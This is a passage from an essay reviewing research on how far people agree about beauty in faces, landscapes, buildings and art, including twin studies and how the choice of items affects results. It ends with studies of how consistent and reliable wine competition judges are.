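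Chamberlain gives agreement in the same study as 66 per cent for faces, 29 for landscapes, 12 for architecture and 8 for art. She does not explain the unit, but her percentages for an earlier study by Vessel appear to be average correlations between pairs of people. If these figures are too, they are all a little lower than the squares, though in the same order. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, agreement was also highest for faces and second highest for landscapes when people pressed keys to keep pictures on the screen instead of rating them.

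Different people had rated each domain, so those who saw landscapes might just have had more similar tastes than those who saw buildings. In a second experiment, Vessel and colleagues had the same people rate landscapes and building exteriors, which they considered the best matched of the five domains. Agreement was again significantly higher for landscapes. Self-consistency did not differ between the two, and they describe it as similar in all the domains. So the greater disagreement about buildings came from differences in people's stable preferences rather than from people being less sure of what they liked.

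An effect of item range is harder to rule out. Bruder and colleagues illustrate the shared taste for landscapes with an example from Vessel's group, in which people tend to agree in liking a picture of an oriental garden and not liking one of a parking lot. If the landscapes varied that much in appeal and the buildings were all reasonably handsome, that alone could explain the difference in agreement.

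The range of items may also explain the very high score for faces. That score implies an agreement of about .7 between individuals, while Hönekopp found .31 to .43 and Leder and colleagues about .5. The ethnic diversity of the faces, which Chamberlain describes, is unlikely to explain the score, because agreement was lowest in Hönekopp's most diverse experiment.

### Unrelated tastes and opposite tastes

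In the study, the correlations between people's ratings of artworks were low but positive, so two people's rankings were almost unrelated. The Max Planck Institute wrongly wrote in its press release that "one person's favorite artwork was likely to be another person's least favorite", which would have made the correlations negative.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each rate 100 paintings, and their ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at .10. Ruth's favourite would rank about 43rd among Daniel's ratings, on average. It could come last, but this would be less likely than if he had ranked the paintings at random. If their ratings correlated at .70, as the study suggests for faces, her favourite would rank about eighth on average.

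Three or more people cannot all have tastes opposite to one another's. If Daniel's ranking is the reverse of Ruth's, and a third person's is the reverse of Daniel's, then the third person's ranking is the same as Ruth's. Among *k* people, the average correlation between pairs cannot be lower than −1 / (*k* − 1), which is about −.05 for 20 people.

Some pairs of people may still have opposite tastes, which a low average level of agreement can conceal. Higashi looked for such people in a dataset of 553 raters and 11,723 figurative and abstract artworks. He used an image-recognition model to extract features from each artwork, then estimated from each person's ratings how much they valued each feature. People differed mainly in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art, or the reverse. Most leaned towards figurative works, and 28 per cent leaned towards abstract ones. Their preferences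 varied continuously rather than forming separate groups, with most people near the middle.

At a mixed exhibition, then, keen admirers of abstract art and of portraits could rank the works in nearly opposite orders. Two people picked at random would not often differ this much. When Higashi considered all the features together, fewer than 10 per cent of raters had preferences that were opposite to the average. The preference for figurative or abstract art also cannot explain the private taste that Leder and colleagues found, because all the paintings in their study were abstract.

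Higashi concludes that people value the same qualities in faces but give them different weight. One person may care a great deal about a quality that matters little to another, but hardly anyone prefers its opposite. Only 1.6 per cent of the 2,501 face raters had preferences that pointed against the average, and none of the 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces did. Photographs fell between faces and art. In one dataset, 29 per cent of raters leaned against the majority on the main dimension, preferring still lifes and close-ups to landscapes and architecture.

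The figures for art may not apply to other groups of people. When 129 people, nearly all Japanese or Chinese, rated 2,345 of the same artworks, only 3.1 per cent had preferences opposed to the average. Higashi cannot tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference. He also interpreted the art data after seeing the results, so his interpretation needs testing on new data.

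### The same people across several domains

In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), those 129 people each rated more than 600 items over two weeks: artworks, photographs of clothes, and one-minute clips of landscapes. The researchers showed twelve items in each domain twice to measure how consistent each person's ratings were. If people agree more about landscapes than about art, these ratings should have shown it.

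Agreement was similar for art (.24), fashion (.19) and landscapes (.23), as was self-consistency (.57, .58 and .59). Using the same ratings, Higashi found that a person's ratings correlated with the average of other people's at .48 for both art and landscapes. The corresponding figures in the study by Vessel and colleagues were .31 for art and .60 for landscapes, so the new data show more agreement about art and less about landscapes.

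Hayashi and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which is lower than an ordinary correlation because it also counts differences in how generously people rate as disagreement. Dividing this correlation by self-consistency suggests that private taste made up between 58 and 67 per cent of the stable differences in the three domains, though these estimates are probably somewhat too high.

The result is a real exception, but it is weaker evidence about landscapes than it looks. The clips came from a collection of videos that people had filmed while walking in 101 countries. Nobody had chosen them as views of nature, so some could easily have shown more buildings than trees. They may also have differed less in appeal than a set of photographs that includes both gardens and parking lots. The art ranged from the Renaissance to Minimalism, which gave people more to agree about than 100 abstract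 paintings would have.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Besides ranking faces, the 37 people in Pham and Chikazoe's study ranked 400 photographs of scenes in groups of 80 and estimated the value in yen of 400 artworks. Average agreement was weak to moderate throughout, and highest for the male faces. Because people ranked the scenes but priced the artworks, the study provides little evidence about whether they agree less about art than about scenes. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes models that predict how beautiful viewers find each moment of a film. The models transferred between viewers less well for *Loving Vincent*, which is made of painted images, than for the film *Home*. That fits the idea that taste in art is more private, though it might also mean that the models' visual features suit paintings less well.

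People whose taste departs from the majority's in one domain are only slightly more likely to depart from it in others. Hayashi and colleagues measured how closely each person's preferences followed the average in each domain, and found correlations of .19 to .29 between domains. Pham and Chikazoe found that pairs of people who ranked male faces alike also tended to rank scenes alike, with a correlation of .39. A person's taste in faces or landscapes is therefore a poor guide to how typical their taste in art will be.

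The table collects the main figures. The "two raters" column gives correlations between individuals, except where an asterisk marks an intraclass correlation, which comes out lower. The next column gives mean-minus-one scores, which are comparable only with one another. The beholder index is the version that excludes generosity.

| Study | Items | Two raters | One rater and the average | Self-consistency | Beholder index |
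|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hönekopp, experiment 1 | White faces | .39–.40 | – | .74 | .49 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 2 | Asian, Black and white faces | .31–.34 | – | .72 | .56 |
| Hönekopp, experiment 3 | White faces | .42–.43 | – | .73 | .44 |
| Leder and colleagues | Male faces | about .5 | – | .80 | .36 |
| Leder and colleagues | Abstract paintings | about .2 | – | .71 | .74 |
| Vessel and colleagues | Faces | – | .85 | similar in all five domains | – |
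| Vessel and colleagues | Landscapes | – | .60 | as above | – |
| Vessel and colleagues | Building interiors | – | .40 | as above | – |
| Vessel and colleagues | Building exteriors | – | .38 | as above | – |
| Vessel and colleagues | Artworks | – | .31 | as above | – |
| Higashi, 2,501 raters | Faces | – | .59 | – | – |
| Pham and Chikazoe | Male faces | .29 | – | – | – |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Artworks | .24* | .48 | .57 | – |
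| Hayashi and colleagues | Fashion photographs | .19* | .43 | .58 | – |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Landscape clips | .23* | .48 | .59 | – |

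## Why agreement is higher for some things than for others

People agree more about faces than about abstract paintings, and in most studies they agree more about landscapes than about buildings. There are at least four possible reasons. Some images may mean much the same to everyone who sees them. Some may show things that matter to everyone in similar ways, as faces do. Tastes in some things may depend more on personal experience. Or the faces in a study may differ more in general appeal than the paintings do. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what would raise or lower agreement.

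### Shared meaning

Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, asked why people agree so much about photographs of real scenes. People might like the same photographs because of their colours and shapes, or because the places in them have similar associations for most people. To find out, Vessel and Rubin assembled visually varied abstract images that showed nothing recognisable, including fractals, kaleidoscope patterns, satellite images and electron microscope pictures. People saw each image for one second and chose between pairs. Each person's choices were consistent for both kinds of image, but people agreed with each other much more about the real scenes.

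Vessel and Rubin concluded that people agree about real scenes because they interpret them in the same way. *The Development of Shared Liking of Representational but not Abstract Art* explains the idea with beaches and car parks, which most people have experienced in similar ways, so pictures of them prompt similar thoughts. By contrast, a kaleidoscope pattern might remind one person of a church window and another of a migraine. If this is right, agreement should fall when people pay less attention to what a scene means, even if its colours and shapes stay the same. Vessel and Rubin found that taste in real scenes became highly individual in settings that played down the scenes' associations.

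They did not record what the images brought to mind. Schepman, Rodway and colleagues (2015) did, in *Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art*, using works by little-known artists. In their first experiment, 18 students rated 20 representational and 20 abstract works. In the second, 24 adults looked at 11 works of each kind, wrote down up to five thoughts for each work, and marked how positive or negative each thought was. They rated how much they liked the works in a separate part of the session. The table shows the average correlation between two people's answers.

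| | Representational works | Abstract works |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, experiment 1 | .33 | .11 |
| Liking, experiment 2 | .21 | .02 |
| Pleasantness of thoughts, experiment 2 | .29 | .03 |
| Interest, experiment 1 | .17 | .17 |
| Interest, experiment 2 | .04 | .08 |
| Colourfulness, experiment 1 | .50 | .55 |

People tended to have pleasant thoughts about the same representational works, but one person's thoughts about the abstract works barely predicted another's. Liking followed the same pattern. Carelessness can't explain the low agreement about abstract works, because the students agreed slightly better about how colourful those works were than about how colourful the representational ones were. Tiredness can't explain it either, although the abstract works always came last in the first experiment. Nobody rated the works twice, so some of the disagreement could be noise. But the women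 in Leder and colleagues' study were almost as consistent in their own ratings of abstract paintings as of faces, so much of the disagreement was probably private taste.

Recognisable content did not make people agree about which works were interesting. What makes a picture interesting seems to differ from what makes it pleasant, and to be less widely shared.

Works with more pleasant associations were also better liked. Across the 11 works of each kind, average liking correlated with the average pleasantness of people's thoughts at .92 for representational art and .61 for abstract art. Schepman and colleagues take this as evidence that associations drive liking more strongly in representational art. But liking a picture may also lead people to write pleasant things about it, which would produce the same correlation. With so few works, the difference between the two correlations only just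 reached significance on a one-sided test.

Photographs of buildings are a problem for this explanation. Everyone recognises a kitchen or an office block, yet in 2018 Vessel and colleagues found much less agreement about buildings than about landscapes. Perhaps a kitchen has happy associations for one person and dreary ones for another. Researchers could check this by asking people to write down their thoughts about buildings, as Schepman and colleagues did with art.

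People can also agree on the impression a picture gives without agreeing on whether they like it. Two people may both find a painting cheerful, for example, when only one of them wants a cheerful painting. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, 100 students in Vienna twice rated three abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter, on 14 scales. The beholder index was .34 for whether a work looked warm or cold, .41 for happy or sad and .43 for heavy or light, so most of the stable variation in these ratings was shared. For liking, the index was .86. The researchers used only three works and chose fairly similar ones, so the exact figures mean little, but they found the same contrast when they repeated the study with 50 new people.

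Strong preferences don't seem to require meaning. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, people judged checkerboards whose black and white squares the researchers had scrambled to different degrees. Most participants favoured either the orderly versions or the random ones. It seems simpler to suppose that some people just like disorder, though each may have had a private association with it. Shared meaning can explain why people agree about a beach, but not all the private taste that appears when meaning is absent.

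### Behavioural relevance

Vessel and colleagues suggested another explanation for their 2018 results. Different people may process faces and landscapes similarly because these things are relevant to everyone's behaviour, while the relevance of buildings and artworks varies from person to person. Starr (2023) gives an evolutionary version of this idea in *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, arguing that people judge faces using shared information that probably comes from evolution, but judge paintings and poems using knowledge they gather over a lifetime, such as what to expect of a sonnet. Both explanations are conjectures that fit the results. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics described the cause as unclear when it announced the findings.

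A direct test would measure how similarly things matter to different people, independently of how far they agree about beauty, and then check whether agreement is higher where that similarity is greater. It would need to include natural things that matter to hardly anyone, such as pebbles, and artefacts that matter to nearly everyone, such as beds. No such test seems to exist. Comparing whole domains, such as faces and paintings, is a poor substitute because they differ in many other ways. Without a separate measure, it is also too easy to explain away counterexamples. People don't agree about houses, although nearly everyone needs somewhere to live, but a defender of the explanation can reply that houses matter to different people in different ways.

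Vessel and Rubin's satellite and microscope images came largely from nature, but they belonged to a set about which people agreed little. This suggests, indirectly, that being natural is not enough to produce agreement if people have no experience with the thing. Voices are harder to explain, because they are as natural as faces and people hear them every day, yet Bruder and colleagues found that taste in voices is highly idiosyncratic.

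In Hönekopp's third experiment, people agreed about as much when rating faces of the opposite sex as when rating faces of their own, with a beholder index averaging about .43 in both cases. If people agree about looks because noticing them helps in choosing a mate, one might expect more agreement about the opposite sex, assuming that most raters are heterosexual. The result therefore doesn't support that explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because people may apply one standard of looks to everybody.

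### Personal history

Twin studies are one way to find out where private taste comes from. Germine, Russell and colleagues studied nearly 800 pairs of Australian twins (*Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, 2015). They had first tested more than 35,000 volunteers on a website, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). Medical News Today reports that two people picked at random showed 48 per cent agreement and 52 per cent disagreement, after adjusting for each person's inconsistency. That is close to the even split Hönekopp found with far fewer raters.

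Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, researchers therefore attribute the difference to genes. In its simplest form, the calculation is

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

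If identical twins correlate at .36 on a trait and fraternal twins at .18, heritability is 36 per cent, meaning that genetic differences account for that share of the variation between people. Researchers attribute any further likeness between twins to their shared home. They call whatever makes identical twins differ "unique environment", which includes chance and measurement error as well as each twin's own experiences.

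In this study, the heritability of individual preferences for faces was 22 per cent, and most of the remaining variation came from each person's unique environment rather than the family home. Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, reached a similar conclusion about who looks trustworthy. But Bignardi and colleagues point out that the measure behind the 22 per cent was nearly the same as a mean-minus-one score, so it measures how typical a person's taste is, not which faces that person prefers.

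Bignardi and colleagues therefore also compared the twins' ratings directly. Averaged over abstract images, scenes and faces, the ratings correlated at .64 for identical twins, .60 for fraternal twins, and .54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. A person's identical twin, with the same genes and the same childhood home, is only a slightly better guide to that person's taste than a stranger. The gap between the strangers' correlation and perfect agreement is .46, and identical twins close .10 of it, or about a fifth. The true share must be somewhat higher, because noise prevents even one person's repeated ratings from matching perfectly. Still, a large part of private taste seems to come from something that twins don't have in common.

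Stable differences between people accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in twins' ratings of abstract images, 44 per cent for faces and 35 per cent for scenes. These figures include differences in generosity, so they are not beholder indices. The figure for faces is close to those from Hönekopp's three experiments, in which private taste and generosity together accounted for 45, 49 and 44 per cent of the variance.

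Genes explained 36 per cent of the variation in how typical a person's taste in scenes was, and 33 per cent for faces. Both figures are within the range of 26 to 41 per cent that Bignardi and colleagues found for generosity. For abstract images, genes explained none of the variation in typicality in the best-fitting model, and the twins' shared home explained 29 per cent. That is unusual, because growing up in the same family has little effect on most adult traits. Bignardi and colleagues suggest that inherited predispositions may constrain taste in natural things more than in artefacts.

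The finding of no genetic influence is uncertain. When the model allowed for both genes and a shared home, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the genetic part reached 37 per cent, so an influence as large as the one for faces remains possible. The researchers checked their other results in a second group of twins, but that group rated no abstract images. Identical twins also agreed about abstract images more than fraternal twins did, which suggests that genes have some effect on which abstract images people like, even if they have none on how typical their taste is. Earlier twin studies don't settle the matter. Two small ones measured how far people's judgments of paintings and drawings matched those of experts, and their estimates of heritability ranged from 0 to 67 per cent.

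Heritability is also weak evidence about the origins of *shared* taste, because it describes differences between people. If evolution had given everyone the same taste in faces, genes would explain why people agreed, but heritability would be zero because nobody would differ. Even if genes influence how far people depart from the common standard, that does not show where the standard came from.

Twin studies don't measure people's experiences, so they attribute taste to experience by elimination. Edward Vessel and others tested one kind of experience directly, as the Association for Psychological Science's *In the “I” of the Beholder* describes. They first asked 33 German speakers to rate museum artworks for beauty and for how much each work related to "things and events that define you as a person". This self-relevance accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in how appealing people found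 the works. However, people may judge a work to be self-relevant because they already like it.

A later experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked 45 Germans about their childhood homes, memories, interests and regular activities. For each person, they made 20 pictures by using an algorithm to give photographs of related subjects the style of an artwork. Everyone rated a mixture of their own pictures, pictures made for another participant, generic pictures and real museum art. They preferred the pictures based on their own lives to those based on somebody else's, and even to the museum art. Picture quality can hardly explain this, because a picture made for one participant could be used as a comparison for another.

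People found pictures more appealing when they related to their memories or identity, but not when they related to their daily activities or goals. Pictures related to their existing preferences and interests were also more appealing, but this is less informative, since we would expect someone who loves sailing to like a picture of a boat.

The experiment shows one way private taste can arise, but it doesn't explain why there is more of it in art than in faces. Faces and landscapes can also prompt personal associations, as when a face reminds someone of a sister or a lake brings back a childhood holiday. Such associations could explain the gap only if they affected people's liking for art more than their liking for faces or landscapes. These experiments didn't test this, because they used only art.

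### Item range

Some of the gap may come from which images researchers choose, rather than from meaning, relevance or personal history. Hönekopp moved the beholder index between .35 and .84 just by choosing different faces from the same sets, and researchers who choose landscapes and buildings could shift it the same way by accident.

According to Starr, the percentages Chamberlain gives for the 2018 comparison are shares of the variance that recurs when people rate the same images again, not correlations between people. Starr gives a beholder index of .34 for faces, .71 for landscapes, .88 for building interiors, .89 for exteriors and .92 for artworks.

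For landscapes, the ratio of shared to private taste is 29 to 71, or .41. For building exteriors it is 11 to 89, or .12. If private taste were equally strong for both, the variance in general appeal would have to be about 3.3 times as large for the landscapes as for the buildings, which means that their average ratings would be spread about 1.8 times as widely. Hönekopp's selections of faces differed tenfold in this variance, so the range of items chosen could account for the entire gap between landscapes and buildings. For faces and artworks, the variance would have to differ by a factor of about 22, which seems unlikely to result from selection alone.

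Leder and colleagues' comparison of faces with abstract paintings allows a better estimate, because they reported the strength of private taste as well as its share. If the paintings had varied as much in general appeal as the faces did, the gap between their indices would have been a little under half as large. The rest of the gap reflects private taste, which was twice as strong for the paintings. The private component for faces was similar in Hönekopp's three experiments (.69, .68 and .61) and in Leder and colleagues' study (.68). Shared meaning, relevance or personal history may explain why private taste was stronger for the paintings, but that difference accounts for only about half of the original gap.

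The range of appeal can be narrow outside a study too. Painters and architects abandon many ideas before anyone sees them, and museums turn away most of what painters finish, but faces aren't selected in this way. The paintings people usually see may therefore be closer to one another in general appeal than the faces they see, and the same may be true of several stories from one author or language model. If so, the low agreement about paintings is real, but it results from the selection and reveals little about how people judge paintings.

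The usual order of domains can change. Vessel and colleagues found much more agreement about faces than about landscapes, but the twins agreed more about scenes than about faces. Their scenes came from Vessel and Rubin's earlier work and included construction sites and classrooms, which most people presumably like less than a garden or a lake. Many of the faces were portraits from research databases, and a quarter came from face-generating software, so they might well differ less in appeal than the faces in Vessel's study. The second group of twins gave similar results with faces from a database chosen to be more true to life, so the portraits probably aren't the whole reason. The wide range of scenes could explain the order in both groups.

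Behavioural relevance fits these results less well. It doesn't explain why agreement was highest for faces in one study and second highest in another. And classrooms and construction sites are artefacts, so including them should have lowered agreement about the scenes.

### Differences between raters

Agreement also depends on who does the rating. Suppose everyone in one book club gives ghost stories 8 points and domestic stories 4, while everyone in another club of the same size does the reverse. Within each club, taste is fully shared and the beholder index is 0. In the two clubs combined, every story averages 6 points. No story has more general appeal than another, so the index is 1, although nobody's taste has changed. Each member's preference now counts as private, even though half the combined group shares it.

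Hönekopp's experiment with Asian, Black and white raters showed only a mild version of this effect, much smaller than the change he produced by selecting different faces. But his Asian and Black raters had lived in Germany for two years on average, and he recruited them at a university or meeting places popular with foreigners. People living in different parts of the world might differ more.

Hönekopp lists a 1995 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, "Their ideas of beauty are, on the whole, the same as ours", among those that stress consensus about looks. But research across cultures often relies on average ratings, and two countries' averages can match closely even when individuals agree only moderately. Higashi compared individuals and found fewer people with opposite tastes in art among Japanese and Chinese raters than in another group, but he could not tell whether culture was the reason.

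Training might bring tastes closer together, as Hume's idea of a joint verdict of true judges suggests. Half of the 100 students in *Warm, lively, rough?* studied art history, and the other half studied psychology and knew much less about art. The art history students agreed more than the psychology students on liking (an index of .81 against .91) and on whether a work looked heavy or light (.38 against .51). But they agreed far less on whether it looked passive or active (.94 against .61). The researchers concluded that expertise had no consistent effect.

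Such differences could easily arise by chance. When the researchers repeated the study with 50 new people who had no special training, the index for passive or active was .80, compared with .61 for the first psychology students. A study of three paintings could also miss a real effect of training. Art history students fall short of Hume's true judges, and the researchers suggest that artists or critics might give different results.

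A level of agreement therefore applies to a particular set of items and group of raters, and quoting it for a whole domain is risky. Hönekopp's finding that taste in faces is about half private applies to photographs of ordinary young adults, rated mostly by other young adults in Germany. It would not hold for a set of film stars, and it might not hold for raters who had never left their home countries.

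## Wine judges and the consistency of a single expert

People who rate the same pictures twice may remember their first scores and repeat them. With wine, an organiser can avoid this by pouring three glasses from one bottle and serving them among other wines without telling the judges. If a judge scores the three glasses differently, the difference is noise rather than taste, since whatever she likes or dislikes about the wine is in every glass.

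Researchers call such glasses blind replicates. The method would be hard to use with stories, which readers recognise within a few lines, and it is imperfect even with wine. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, points out that temperature and contact with air may change a wine between glasses, and the taste of the previous wine can carry over. Tasting the glasses in one sitting also leaves out some of the noise that would appear from week to week.

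### Three glasses from one bottle

Robert Hodgson, a retired statistics professor who owns a winery, joined the advisory board of the California State Fair's wine competition, which gave him the chance to test its judges. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports the results for 2005 to 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 judges took part, in panels of four. Each panel received a series of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle.

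About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave one glass of a wine a bronze and another glass of it a gold. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the judges' ratings varied by 4 points either way on a 100-point scale, and only about one judge in ten regularly stayed within 2 points. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine, a wine needs 80 points for bronze, 85 for silver and 90 for gold. A 4-point change is therefore nearly as large as the 5-point gap between one medal and the next.

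Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. Bodington's "vinegar axiom" may explain this. In *Wine Stars & Bars* (2025), he suggests that even an unskilled judge can pick out a badly flawed wine, and that everyone would rank pure vinegar last. A spoiled wine is so much worse than the others that an error of a few points doesn't change its rank. Good wines are closer in quality, so the same error can turn a silver into a gold. If this explanation is right, judges award gold medals in the part of the range where they are least consistent.

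Hodgson also used an analysis of variance, which separates the effect of the wines from other influences, to find out what affected each panel's awards. Only about half of the panels based their awards solely on the quality of the wine. Something else also affected the other panels' awards, but it was not necessarily random. For example, one judge could have been severe or had a lasting dislike of sweet wines.

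### Gold medals and a weighted coin

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) examined whether different competitions favour the same wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those gold medallists received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that winning gold in one competition was statistically independent of winning it in another.

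*Fun With Statistics*, a blog post that quotes a newspaper essay about the study, puts a wine's chance of gold at about 9 per cent in any one competition. Hodgson took wines with the same number of entries, such as five, and counted how many golds each had won. The pattern was almost identical to what he would have got by tossing a coin with a 9 per cent chance of heads five times for each wine. Out of 1,000 wines, such a coin would give 624 no gold, 309 one, 61 two and 6 three or more.

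At these odds, a wine has a 31 per cent chance of winning at least one gold if entered in four competitions and a 48 per cent chance if entered in seven. Luck alone could therefore produce Hodgson's 47 per cent if producers entered each of these wines in about seven competitions.

The 84 per cent is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. Even if the gold medallists really were better wines, with only a 30 per cent chance of winning nothing each time they competed again, 88 per cent of them would win nothing at least once in six more competitions.

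The independence of the gold medals is much better evidence. If two competitions' scores followed a bell curve and correlated at only .30, and each competition gave gold to its top 9 per cent, a wine that won gold at one would have about a 20 per cent chance of gold at the other. That is more than twice the 9 per cent expected by chance, and with so many wines Hodgson would probably have noticed the difference.

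His result is hard to reconcile with newer data from the State Fair. *Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) analysed the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines. Bodington later reported that when pairs of judges scored the same wines in 2019, the correlations between their scores were mostly between .3 and .7. That is at least as high as typical agreement about faces. If the correlations among four judges average .5, their mean score has a reliability of .80 by the formula for alpha, so a second panel of similar judges should give gold to many of the same wines.

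Judges on the same panel may agree partly because they taste under the same conditions. Some judges told Bodington that it is tempting to mark up a dry, acidic wine after several sweet, alcoholic ones. If a whole panel tastes in the same order, its members will all favour that wine, but a panel elsewhere, tasting in a different order, won't. State Fair judges also score on a form that lists each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, and any assumptions they share about these would bring their scores closer together. Judges may also have improved since 2003, when the medals Hodgson studied were awarded. The two findings at least show that agreement within one panel doesn't tell us how much competitions agree with each other.

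### How many judges are consistent

Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, studied a much larger group. Over 15 years, they collected scores from 571 people taking an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute, three quarters of them winemakers. The tasters marked each wine's overall quality out of 20. They knew the researchers were checking their consistency, but not which wines appeared twice.

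Gawel and Godden used more than one measure because a taster can be consistent in one way and not in another. Someone who marks every wine 2 points higher the second time still puts the wines in the same order. They tested whether each taster's second scores followed the first, and the result was statistically significant for two thirds of tasters with red wines and half with white wines. If everyone had been guessing, only about one in twenty would have passed at the usual threshold. Most tasters also gave the same wine two scores that were close together. Most gave clearly different scores to different wines, so this closeness didn't come from giving everything a middling mark.

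The researchers suggest that tasters did better with reds because they could see the colour, which tends to be deeper in wines with more flavour. Some of their consistency with reds may therefore come from seeing the wine rather than tasting it.

Hodgson set a higher bar in another paper, *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (2009). He used weighted kappa, a measure of consistency that allows for lucky matches and counts large discrepancies more heavily than small ones:

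weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A judge who always repeats her verdict scores 1, and one who does no better than chance scores 0. Hodgson proposed a score of .7 as the minimum for an expert. In both the State Fair and the Australian study, fewer than 30 per cent of the judges reached it.

The threshold is a matter of choice, and whether a judge reaches it depends partly on the wines. Suppose a judge's two verdicts on the same wine differ by a fifth of a medal on average. If her verdicts on two wines picked at random differ by a whole medal on average, her kappa is .80 and she counts as an expert. If the wines are so similar that those verdicts differ by only half a medal, her kappa is .60 and she fails, though she is as consistent as before.

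A similar problem affects comparisons between professions. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared earlier studies of wine judging with research on six other fields, including medicine, auditing and weather forecasting. On average, wine judges were substantially less consistent with themselves than other professionals were, and agreed with one another less. Ashton found little support for regarding wine judges as experts. But patients probably differ more in how ill they are than wines in a competition differ in quality, which would make doctors look more consistent even if their judgments were just as noisy.

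In every field, people agreed with themselves more than with their colleagues. For wine, this suggests that some of the disagreement between judges is stable. Ashton treats agreement as a requirement for expertise. That makes sense for weather forecasters, whose forecasts turn out right or wrong, but two wine experts may not have to like the same wines.

*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017), also by Bodington, covers four tastings with hidden replicates. Judges seldom gave the replicates identical ratings, but the ratings were closer than chance would explain. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds within two ranks. The results depended on how the tasting was run and on how much the repeated wine differed from the others.

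### The charge of junk science

Hodgson gives good reason to doubt that we can learn much about a wine from one gold medal, but most of the Australian tasters could not have got their results by guessing. It therefore seems wrong to dismiss wine judging as junk science, as many people have because of results like Hodgson's. It also seems wrong to dismiss his comparison of competitions as "hogwash", as a competition organiser in Los Angeles County did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*.

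Fatigue may account for some of the noise. Thirty wines is a lot to taste in one flight, and the University of California, Davis, warns prospective judges that the order of the wines and the timing of breaks can affect their scores. Bodington cites an experiment in which knowledgeable tasters were even more likely than novices to favour the first and last wines in a series. A judge who is erratic by the twenty-fifth glass might be reliable over dinner. But competitions award medals after long flights, so fatigue would still make the medals less reliable. Researchers could measure the effect of fatigue by comparing the same judges' consistency in short and long flights.

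Medal bands exaggerate some small changes in score. If a judge thinks a wine lies exactly on the border between silver and gold, and her scores vary by a point or so, she has only a one in four chance of giving all three glasses of it the same medal. This makes it less surprising that so few of Hodgson's judges stayed within one medal group. But it can't explain the judges who went from bronze to gold, which is a change of at least 6 points under the international thresholds, from 84 to 90.

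Judges may decide on a medal first and then choose a score to fit, giving 89 to a wine they think doesn't deserve gold. In 8,400 ratings made with those thresholds, Bodington and a colleague found unusually many scores just below each medal's cutoff. If judges do score this way, one who gives the same wine a different medal has changed their mind about its class, even when the scores are only a point apart.

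The similarity of the wines lowers correlations and kappa, and makes it harder for competitions to agree on the best wines. It does not explain the 4-point swings, because the judges were scoring wine from a single bottle. But it makes those swings matter more, since a 4-point error can easily reverse the order of two good wines but would rarely lift a faulty wine above a fine one.

Some of the consistent judges whom defenders of wine judging often cite may have been lucky. If all 65 judges in a given year were equally inconsistent, and each had a one in ten chance of keeping three scores within one medal group, about six or seven would do so by chance. Some of those whose scores ranged from bronze to gold may likewise have been ordinary judges having a bad day. To find out who is more consistent, organisers would have to test the same judges again, which a few competitions do.

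Wine judges' self-consistency also can't be fairly compared with that of people who rate pictures, because Hodgson's judges didn't know they were tasting the same wine again. People might rate pictures less consistently too if they didn't recognize the ones they had already seen.

### What averaging can remove

If judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores divides the typical error by the square root of the number of judges. If three judges each err by about 4 points, their average errs by about 2.3. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores made them more consistent for red wines, though the improvement was less clear for white wines. They concluded that Australian competitions were right to use small panels.

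A panel can still do worse than its best member. Suppose one judge typically errs by 2 points and another by 4. Their average errs by about 2.2 points, so the organiser would do slightly better to ignore the second judge. Giving the steadier judge four times as much weight reduces the error to about 1.8. This follows the general rule of weighting each judge by the inverse of the variance of her errors, which the statistician William Cochran worked out in 1937. Most competitions weight all judges equally, but Bodington notes that a judge who spreads her scores widely still has more influence on the total than one who keeps them within a few points.

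To use Cochran's rule, an organiser has to know how noisy each judge's scores are, and comparing judges with one another doesn't show that. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington measured how closely each judge's scores could be predicted from those of others. About 10 per cent of the judges were indistinguishable from people scoring at random. He later argued that such a judge is in effect a random number generator and should have no influence on the results. But a judge with steady, unusual tastes could also fail to match anyone else. Hidden replicates would distinguish the two, because only the judge with unusual tastes would score the same wine consistently.

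One of Bodington's own examples shows how easy this mistake is to make. At the Judgment of Paris, a blind tasting of Californian and French wines in 1976, eleven people scored ten white wines. He singles out two of the organisers, Patricia Gallagher and Steven Spurrier, as having the lowest correlations with the others, and suggests that scores like theirs shouldn't count. Yet Gallagher's scores correlated with those of two judges at .70 and .62. They barely correlated with the scores of five other judges, whose scores correlated with one another at .63 or higher. This looks more like two groups with different tastes than one person scoring at random. Ten wines are too few to be sure, and the judges talked during the tasting, which may have made some of their scores more alike.

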